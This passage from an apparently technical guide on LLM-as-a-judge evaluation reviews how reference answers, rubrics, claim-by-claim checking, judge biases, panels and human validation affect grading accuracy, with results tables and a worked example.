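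*Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a metric from the RAGAS software library whose scale has only three levels: no agreement with the reference, partial agreement and exact agreement. The judge marks each response twice, with the order of the reference and the response swapped the second time, and the program averages the two marks, which reduces any effect of the order.

A rubric replaces one large decision with several small ones. Developers can write it for each question, or the judge can derive it from the reference answer, as in JFinBench's essays. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that health evaluations now have models mark responses against criteria written by experts. A rubric makes it clear where an answer lost marks, but it takes expert time to write, and it only covers what its author thought to include. (Some developers also use rubrics as training rewards.)

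### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot change it. Many prompts therefore ask for the reasoning first. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 both ways on 4,482 responses that people had marked, using questions with either a fixed set of possible answers or a numerical answer. GPT-4 was right 84.2% of the time when it gave the verdict first, and 88.4% of the time when the prompt listed the steps of the comparison and asked for the reasoning before the verdict. Some of the gain may have come from the listed steps rather than the order.

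Asking the judge to reason first does not always help. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. Agreement was 72.3% with the plain prompt and 71.2% with a prompt that asked for an explanation first. Reasoning first is still a sensible default when the judge compares an answer with a reference, partly because it leaves a record that people can check. It probably matters less for current models that reason before they write any output.

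### GPT-4 with and without a reference answer

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, measured how much GPT-4's ratings depended on having a reference answer. They took 15 examples from each of 20 tasks and collected responses from small models, in English and Swedish. Three people rated each response from 1 to 3 for naturalness, relatedness and correctness, and the majority rating for correctness became the standard. GPT-4 received the same scale and nearly the same instructions, and had to write out its reasoning before returning all three ratings as JSON. A second run used the same prompt without the reference answer.

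Agreement here means pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of responses to the same task on which the grader and people rated the same response higher or both rated the two equally. The results below are for English. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference, and BERTScore uses a small language model to measure similarity in meaning.

| Grader | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
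| GPT-4 with the reference | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 without the reference | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Removing the reference lowered GPT-4's score by 0.25 on short answers and 0.09 on long ones. Across all the English tasks, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.62. A score of 0.62 is poor because a grader that gave every response the same mark would have scored about 0.56, since people rated both responses the same in about 56% of pairs.

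Most of the loss in agreement came from GPT-4 marking too leniently without the reference. On responses that people had given the lowest mark, it agreed with them 88% of the time with the reference and 65% without it. Its agreement on the highest marks hardly changed (81% and 84%).

On long answers, the reference helped less and sometimes misled GPT-4. Tasks such as writing a title have many good responses, and GPT-4 was too strict with those that differed from the reference. It was too lenient when the task was to reword a question as much as possible, often giving full marks to responses that changed only one word. These "long" answers were also quite short, often a sentence or a title, so the figure of 0.58 is weak evidence about answers of several paragraphs.

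### Newer judges, references and source texts

Judges have improved since then, but work from 2025 and 2026 still finds that they grade better when they have something to compare the answer with. The studies of answer matching found the same for short answers. The evidence on long answers is more scattered, and much of it measures something other than accuracy.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, mark essays from the Thai bar exam. It reports their agreement as α, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly. With the marking rules and the reference answer, α was 0.77. It fell to 0.57 without the rules and to 0.47 without the reference answer. Human examiners given both reached only 0.36. These figures show that recent judges agree less when they have to work out the law themselves. They don't show which judge was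 right, since judges can also agree on a wrong mark.

Shi and colleagues found that 11 open judges also chose better between two answers when given a reference, in this case one written by GPT-4o. The gain depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt included the reference but little guidance, the judges agreed with people 74.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best comparable prompt without a reference. Agreement rose to 79.1% when the prompt told them to check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it. All the judges were weaker than GPT-4o.

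A source text can be more useful to a judge than a reference answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a floor to a house, then answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge that received only this answer found no error in three runs. When it also received the passages, it identified a price per square foot in one of them.

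They then compared three judges, with and without the source text, on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, so paying for a stronger judge did not make up for the missing text.

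Giving the judge the whole source is rarely necessary. With only the most relevant 11% of it, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Numbering the source's sentences in the prompt and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

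In the same experiments, reference answers helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, a correct reference summary was no more useful than giving the judge nothing (0.552 against 0.565). Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can include different facts from the reference, and a judge may mistake the difference for an error, much as GPT-4 did with titles in 2024.

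Judges do not always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false reference answers and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. That would sometimes compensate for a faulty reference, but the score would then no longer measure agreement with it.

It makes sense to give the judge the source text when the task has one, and a reference answer when the question has only one right answer. If an open question comes with a reference answer, the judge also needs an instruction that other answers can be good. When a long answer draws on general knowledge instead of a source text, the judge needs evidence from elsewhere.

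### Checking claims one by one

FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks every one against a knowledge source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how later methods tried to fix FActScore's weaknesses. FActScore's extraction step was designed for biographies and does not carry over to other subjects. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other topics by adding two steps, one that rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the company" and one that drops irrelevant claims. It then searches the web for evidence on each remaining claim. Critics found that the relevance step also removed many claims that could have been checked.

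VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute, so it can skip opinions and advice. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as built for efficiency, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and searches only when the model is unsure of a claim. It also reads whole documents instead of search snippets, which often leave out the relevant passage. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran four claim-by-claim methods, including FActScore and SAFE, with GPT-5.4 instead of their original models, so differences between the models did not affect the comparison.

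The score depends on how the judge splits the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting in the style of FActScore often divides sentences too finely and loses their qualifications. For example, "The minister said that exports might fall" could become "exports will fall". The verdicts on the claims can also be combined in different ways. To compare several methods, *DeepFact* (2026) counted a sentence as contradicted if any of its claims was contradicted, otherwise as inconclusive if any was inconclusive, and as supported only if all were supported.

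Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a response that makes only one claim scores 100% if that claim is true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore also reports the number of supported claims as a measure of detail. It uses a judge to mark helpfulness separately, because a response can be accurate and still not answer the question.

Zhang tested whether it matters if the judge splits up the response or the reference, using 200 ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. For every question, the judge marked a full copy of the reference, which should be labelled supported, and a response covering only the first half of the reference's answers, which should be labelled partially supported. The table shows the percentage of labels each judge got right.

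| What the judge does | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each claim in the response | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Gives an overall verdict | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Checks each claim in the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Checks both sets of claims | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

A judge that checks only the claims in a half answer may find them all true and miss what was left out. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half answers as partial this way. Checking the answer against the reference's claims was much more accurate than asking for an overall verdict, and used about 28% more tokens.

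The labels favoured checking the reference's claims, however, because they rewarded coverage of the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, every judge was at least as accurate when it checked the response's claims as when it gave an overall verdict. Zhang also relabelled 60 answers by hand, accepting those that were correct but not exhaustive. Under those labels, checking the reference's claims was the least accurate method for all three judges, though only by a few answers. Developers therefore have to decide whether they are marking truth or coverage before they choose a method.

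### One answer, three scores

Suppose a model gives this 150-word answer to the question of why bridges have expansion joints:

> Bridges have expansion joints because their decks change length with the temperature. Steel and concrete both lengthen when they warm in the sun and shorten when they cool at night. A steel deck 100 metres long grows by about 5 centimetres when its temperature rises by 40 degrees Celsius between winter and summer. An expansion joint is a gap between two sections of the deck that gives them room to move towards and away from each other. Metal plates or rubber seals usually cover the gap so that cars and bicycles can cross it smoothly. Without joints, the deck would push against its supports in summer and could crack or buckle. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because its deck had no room to expand. Dirt that collects in the gap can stop it from closing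 fully on hot days.

The sentence about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is false. The bridge did collapse in 1940, but it fell because wind made its deck twist. Everything else is true.

The overall verdict on an answer with such an error depends on the judge's instructions. If any false statement makes an answer incorrect, this one scores 0. If the judge only has to check whether the response agrees with the reference, the score might well be 1, since the explanation of the joints is right. On the 0-to-5 scale that Huang and colleagues wrote for factual questions, the answer would probably get a 4, which allows minor errors.

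The answer scores 3/3 because it covers all three points of the earlier key-point rubric (the change in length, the room for that change and the prevention of damage).

Claim-by-claim checking splits the answer into 12 claims. The second sentence contains two, one about steel and one about concrete, and the sentence about pushing and cracking also contains two. The false sentence contains two as well, that the bridge collapsed in 1940 and that it did so for lack of room to expand. The other six sentences contain one each. With good evidence, the judge finds 11 of the 12 claims supported, so the score is 0.92.

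| Method | Full answer | Without the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, where any false statement fails the answer | 0 | 1 |
| Key-point rubric | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 11/12 | 10/10 |

The scores differ because each method has a different denominator. The overall verdict treats the answer as one unit, so a single error can decide it. Claim-by-claim checking divides by the number of claims in the answer, so padding the answer with true claims raises the score. Eight more would bring it to 19/20, or 0.95, with the false statement still there. The rubric divides by the items its author chose to look for, and none of them concerns the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, so an error about the bridge doesn't lower the score.

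The score depends on the evidence the judge uses as well as the method. If the judge checked the 12 claims against the reference answer alone, it would find support for only five, because the reference has nothing about steel plates, dirt or how far a deck grows. The score would drop to 0.42, even though most of the seven rejected claims are true.

This kind of rubric measures key-point recall, the share of the expected points that an answer contains. It does not penalise false additions unless it includes a line that deducts points for them. JFinBench's exception for statements that contradict a key point would not apply here, because the claim about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge contradicts none of the three. A line that deducts one point for each false statement would lower the score to 2/3. To apply it, the judge would have to know why the bridge fell or have a source that explains it, because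 the reference answer does not cover the collapse.

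## Where judges go wrong on long answers

Zheng and colleagues (2023) described three biases in judges' preferences, towards answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own model. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy against reference answers. They marked about 25,000 answers from five systems by hand and released the marks as a dataset called EVOUNA. Their judge, GPT-3.5, received the question, the reference answers and the response, and replied yes or no.

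On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human marks on 93.6% of the short answers from a system that searched Wikipedia, but on only 69.5% of the long answers from Bing Chat. Two human markers agreed with each other on about 96% of both. Simply checking whether the response contained the reference answer worked better than GPT-3.5 on Bing Chat's answers, matching the human marks on 82.3% of them. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted. It accepted 54% of Bing Chat's answers, while people accepted about 80%. As a result, it ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, although people ranked it at or near the top.

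### Two large tests from 2026

Newer judges still fall short of people on long answers. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested these judges on 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions. The answers were typically a few hundred words long, and the questions came from Chinese exam papers and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two experts checked every reference answer. Annotators picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The judges had the same reference and the same three options.

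| Marker | Same choice as the annotators |
|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) | 52.6% |
| Length alone | 47.7% |

Fan and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by matching human answers with similar exam marks or upvotes, and by taking the other answers from two old models of similar strength. GPT-5 scored 75.6% and 68.9% on two earlier tests of judges, so its 62.5% here partly reflects the choice of pairs. Judges also avoided ties. Of the English pairs that people had called equal, GPT-4o called only 9.2% equal, the best result among the seven judges compared.

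Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens, in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with expert judgements. They tested seven models, one of them with and without its reasoning mode, for a total of eight judges. Each judge marked the texts with no help, with a rubric, with a reference (an answer, an expert's report or other evidence, depending on the task), and with both. For the first task in the table, accuracy is the share of right-or-wrong verdicts that match the experts' labels. For the others, it is the share of pairs that the judge ordered as the experts did. The figures are averages over the eight judges.

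| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer of a long chain of reasoning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Research reports, plain text | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Research reports, original layout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
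| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – | – |

Average accuracy across all judges and conditions was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two texts. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67. A reference added 27 points when the judge only had to check a final answer, but about 2 points on average across the other tasks that had references. A rubric helped most with plain-text research reports, where the quality criteria were explicit, but it made judges less accurate on the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews.

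Combining the two did not add their gains together. Some of the loss occurred because long prompts exceeded the judges' input limits, and Chen and colleagues counted a missing verdict as an error. On the structure of surveys, GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 with the rubric and 0.15 with both, which is so far below chance that many of its prompts probably failed. A model's general ability also poorly predicted its accuracy as a judge. GPT-5.2 scored lower on average than several open models, and Qwen3-32B did worse with its reasoning mode on (0.53) than off (0.58).

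Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Accepting false statements in fluent text

A long answer can surround an invented detail with correct ones, and a judge that grades on overall impression may accept the whole answer. Researchers detect this error by having people check the same answers or by planting known errors in answers. Even GPT-4 accepted some of the unsupported answers that Kamalloo and colleagues collected in 2023.

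Fan and colleagues sorted the errors of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, by cause. Most often, the judges misidentified the key points or failed to penalise irrelevant and false material. Less often, they contradicted themselves in their reasoning or produced output in the wrong format.

Chen and colleagues report two cases where the judge's score was well above the human score. In one, a chemist asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but it mostly covered simulation software in general and had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The other question was about a protocol called Streamable HTTP, but the response mostly described a different streaming feature with a similar name. The judge treated the two as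 the same and gave the response 8.85, against a human score of 5.37.

Newer judges can also be stricter than people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive 2026 judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with human ratings. They also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of marks and writes no text. For one of their nine sets of ratings, three crowd workers rated each of 120 answers to questions from the same Reddit forum for factuality, formality and amount of information. The answers had a median length of about 100 words.

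Jev's mark for factuality differed from the raters' on 59.3% of the answers, compared with less than 20% for each of the other two criteria. General strictness explains only part of the gap. After Rao and Callison-Burch shifted everyone's marks to the most favourable level, the judges' agreement with the raters on factuality was still 12.7 points below the raters' agreement with one another.

However, the raters were not always right. They gave 50 of the 120 answers the top level, "entirely accurate", while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it marked. Two of the answers the raters placed at that level contained false claims, one that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes, and the other that an SD card needs no power supply. All three language-model judges marked both answers down and named the error. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the raters' errors, though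 two cases are too few to tell how often this happened.

The best-supported remedies, described earlier, are giving the judge the source text and having it check claims one by one. More detailed criteria can also help. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate 2,079 answers for correctness and informativeness, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. On ambiguous factual questions, a more detailed prompt raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.55. On another set, made from Wikipedia pages, it made no real difference (0.51 and 0.49).

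### Favouring longer answers

A judge has a length bias if it gives extra credit for length itself. Higher scores for longer answers don't prove a bias, because longer answers often contain more information. A better test is to compare the judge's scores with people's scores for the same answers.

Xian and colleagues sorted answers by length into five equal groups. On open questions from Yahoo! Answers, scores from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 rose more steeply with length than people's scores. Unlike people, the judges seldom gave a long answer a low score. The researchers write in their introduction that these judges have no length bias, but they report one in their analysis and conclusion.

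GPT-3.5 made the opposite error in EVOUNA, rejecting long correct answers, probably because the task was different. Extra material can obscure the match when a judge compares an answer with a short reference, but it can look like thoroughness when the judge rates quality on a scale.

Length alone is a poor predictor of where a judge will fail, because its effect on accuracy varied across the datasets in LongJudgeBench. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without a reference or rubric. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, chains of reasoning and research reports in their original layout. It peaked in the second-shortest group on plain-text reports and followed no common pattern on medical reviews. On creative writing, some judges did better on the longer texts. The benchmark does not measure whether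 judges prefer longer answers.

Xian and colleagues suggest penalising redundancy and adjusting scores for the amount of relevant information, but they did not test either. Better evidence supports telling the judge to mark down material that goes beyond the reference answer. Shi and colleagues included that instruction in a prompt that raised agreement with people by about five points. The instruction suits questions with a complete reference answer but would be unfair on open questions.

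### Favouring its own style

Judges may also overrate answers from their own model or a related one. Testing for this requires comparing their scores with scores from humans or other judges, since a judge may rate its own model highly because that model's answers are better.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' estimates of models' accuracy with the accuracy found by people, who checked whether each answer contained the reference answer. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several searches, every model that also served as a judge estimated its own accuracy higher than the other judges did. In a separate ranking based on preferences, GPT-4 placed another version of GPT-4 second, while people's votes had placed that version fourth.

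Xian and colleagues compared three models that marked their own answers and one another's. The table shows how often each judge scored the first model's answer above the second's.

| Comparison | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 as judge | Gemini 2.0 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 over GPT-4o | 66% | 81% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 over Gemini 2.0 | 84% | 94% | 61% |
| GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 | 74% | 74% | 53% |

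Claude and Gemini each got their best results when they were the judge. The evidence that GPT-4o favours itself is weaker, because it did better against Claude when Gemini was the judge than when GPT-4o was. People did not mark these answers, so we can't tell from the figures whether a judge favoured itself or the other judges were harsh. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, and Xian and colleagues recommend relying on rankings more than on scores.

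In a newer study, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) found that judges marking short answers were not meaningfully more lenient towards models from their own provider. They used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to mark answers about English and Kiswahili, and counted how often each judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected. But their prompt allowed only differences in capitals, hyphens and spaces, so style could have little effect on the marks. For long answers, it is still sensible to use a judge from a provider whose models are not in the test.

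### Prompt wording and the order of answers

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Verga and colleagues measured GPT-4's agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree. On the same questions, kappa ranged from 0.518 with a prompt that contained no examples to 0.725 with one that told GPT-4 not to "overthink" or worry about whether the answer was true in the wider world. The same instruction severely reduced GPT-3.5's agreement with people, so a prompt tuned for one judge may not suit another.

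In EVOUNA, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy in judging Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4%, but lowered it on the short answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. Asking it to give reasons for its judgement cut its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers to 55.6%. Xian and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave more high scores with a short prompt than with a longer one. They also tried nine versions of a prompt, with different parts missing or in a different order, and no version worked best for answers from every model. Developers therefore need to test the exact prompt against human marks, and do so again when they change the judge.

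When a judge compares two answers, their order affects its choice. To detect this bias, evaluators swap the answers and count how often the judge picks the same position both times. Chen and colleagues ran this test without a reference or rubric.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
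| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and average the results. This stops either position from gaining an advantage, but it can't show which answer is better if the judge chose by position alone. A judge that picks the first answer both times is right once and wrong once, so it scores half a point for that pair.

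A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 almost always kept its choice when the two responses were swapped, yet its accuracy was 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was very inconsistent. If DeepSeek declared few ties, its accuracy on the pairs where it kept its choice must have been about 0.72. For a judge like that, it may be better to keep only the consistent choices and send the other pairs to a person. Marking each response separately against a reference avoids inconsistency from response order because there is no second response to compare.

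### Unstable verdicts

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna make 82 marking decisions twice, and it gave the same mark both times on 71 of them. A single run can therefore exaggerate or hide a small difference between two models.

Part of the variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it to 0 reduces the randomness but can make some judges much less accurate. In tests by Fan and colleagues, lowering it from 1 to 0 hardly affected GPT-4o's accuracy (57.5% and 57.9%), but accuracy fell from 60.9% to 31.0% for o1-mini and from 58.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. On the English questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 2.7%, far worse than random choice, so most of its replies were probably unusable.

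Random variation in a judge's marks affects a ranking more when the models' scores are close. With GPT-4o as the judge, Xian and colleagues found that the ranks of ten models on ambiguous factual questions stayed the same at every temperature, because the average scores were far apart (3.03 to 8.66). On the Wikipedia questions, where scores ranged only from 6.60 to 8.62, GPT-4o's own rank moved from fourth to sixth at a temperature of 0.3 and to second at 0.7. Repeating the marking and averaging the results reduces this variation but does not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

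### Wrong references and mistaken beliefs

When a judge's own knowledge conflicts with the reference, it can err by relying on either one. For an EVOUNA question about the first chief minister of West Bengal, the reference was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but GPT-3.5 accepted a response that named Bidhan Chandra Roy. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. Verga and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-4's poor results with their standard prompt. Telling GPT-4 to ignore outside facts improved its results, which supports that explanation.

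Evaluators can test for this by swapping in false references, which judges often ignored in the 2026 experiment described earlier. But following the reference gives the right mark only when the reference is correct. Wang and colleagues kept some references that contained factual errors and based the human marks on them, so a judge that accepted the true answer instead would have counted as wrong.

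Evaluators need to find faulty references separately. For LFQA-E, Fan and colleagues discarded a reference if either of two experts objected to it. Lelièvre and colleagues found gaps in their list of accepted answers during development, when many models gave the same answer to a question and the judges marked it wrong, though it was a valid synonym missing from the list. When strong models agree with one another but not with the reference, a person should check the question. It would also help to let the judge flag a suspected fault in the reference separately from its verdict, so that the judge's disagreement with the reference doesn't affect the score.

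### Where judges match people

Judges agree much more closely with people when they have a clear reference and a narrow question to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Verga and colleagues' annotators decided only whether a response contained the reference answer. Command R, a small model judging alone, agreed with them at a kappa of 0.902. On LongJudgeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly judged the final answer of a long chain of reasoning 89% of the time with a reference and 60% without one. The texts were equally long in both cases, so the difference was how much the judge had to work out for itself.

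Judges do fairly well even on specialist content when the marking of a long answer is split into narrow decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch had the three language-model judges decide whether chemistry answers and chatbot replies about health met specific criteria. The judges agreed with teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of the chemistry decisions, and with physicians on 70% to 80% of the health ones. By contrast, judges in LongJudgeBench's medical task must decide which of two reviews has more insight, and their average accuracy stayed close to 0.5 with or without a reference. The breadth of that question adds to the difficulty, as does the specialist knowledge it requires.

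Judges can also go wrong because they don't know the unwritten conventions human raters use. On essays by learners of English, the three judges gave the same mark as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 51% of the time. When the judges' marks differed from the raters', they were nearly always too low. Adding one level to every mark would have raised the judges' agreement with the raters to between 47% and 60%. The raters had trained on essays by such learners and presumably knew what "some errors" meant for this group, but the judges had only the written scale. The judges came closest to the raters on cohesion, where the scale names visible features such as transitional words, and did worst on grammar, where the levels differ mainly in words like "some" and "many".

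Some of the disagreement between judges and human raters arises because the raters disagree with each other. On the Reddit answers, a single crowd worker matched the average of the other two only 55% of the time. All three judges did better, at 65% to 72%. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68%, so high agreement on this set is weak evidence that a judge evaluated the content of the answers.

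### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Verga and colleagues proposed panels after finding that the ranking of models on one set of questions changed drastically depending on the judge. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the panel's agreement with people, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

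| Questions | Panel | Claude 3 Haiku | Command R | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.859 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it barely beat its own best member, and on HotpotQA Haiku did slightly better alone. Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 also came from GPT-4's weak prompt, since a better one raised GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. However, the panel was fairer between the models it marked. Its errors in estimating their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

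Lelièvre and colleagues used the same approach with newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash). All three gave the same verdict on 97.0% of the short Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones, and a majority vote settled the rest. But judges can agree on a wrong verdict. If a valid synonym is missing from the reference list and the prompt forbids synonyms, all three judges should reject it, and the majority verdict will be wrong.

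The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err with probability *e*, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

3*e*² − 2*e*³.

If three judges each misjudge 20% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misjudges 10.4%. But if all three misjudge the same 10% of answers and only their other errors are independent, each judge's error rate is still 20% while the panel's rises to 13.1%. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the panel's rate below 10%.

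Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often made the same errors. On the 84 wrong marks in which Jev was most confident, the three language-model judges had given the same wrong mark in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same providers repeated nearly as many of these errors. Panels that took the median mark were never reliably more accurate than their best member, but they can still be useful because developers seldom know in advance which judge will be best.

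Shared errors are more common on some tasks than others. On the English part of LFQA-E, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B each matched the annotators on more than 60% of pairs but agreed with each other hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.055), roughly as they would if their errors were independent. Even with independent errors, a majority vote of three judges with 62% accuracy would reach only about 68%, while people reached 83% on these questions. Disagreement within a panel is an easy way to find answers that need human marking, but people also have to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

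## Checking the judge against people and correcting the score

A judge can be accurate on one benchmark and poor on another, so developers need to measure its errors against human marks on their own questions. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Of the 61 that used automatic graders, only 14 checked the grader against human marks. The check takes some human time, but it also lets developers correct the score for the judge's errors.

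### Marking a sample by hand

The sample should be random and come from the answers the score will cover, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. At least two people mark each answer independently, with the same instructions and reference answer as the judge. They should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer, since either could influence them. The developers then measure how much the markers agree, and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third marker. If the markers often disagree, the instructions are probably unclear or the questions have no single right answer, and the developers will not learn much from comparing the judge with them.

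*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. Its benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law includes 876 questions that people sent to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o marked each response 1 if it was factually correct and sufficiently complete compared with the official reply, and 0 otherwise. To check this judge, two of the authors independently marked GPT-4o's own answers. They could consult the official replies and the relevant legal texts, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa = 0.88).

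| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The table gives

agreement = 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%

sensitivity = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85

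specificity = 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97.

This judge rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected about one in seven correct answers, mostly when the answer was more detailed than a brief official answer.

To compute Cohen's kappa, suppose that people accepted 72.0% of the answers at random and the judge accepted 62.1% at random. They would then agree on

0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553

of the answers. Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

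kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

By this measure, the judge agreed with people less than the two people agreed with each other.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

High agreement is easy to reach when most answers deserve the same mark. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with people on 90% of them. The judge's sensitivity is 1, but its specificity and kappa are both 0.

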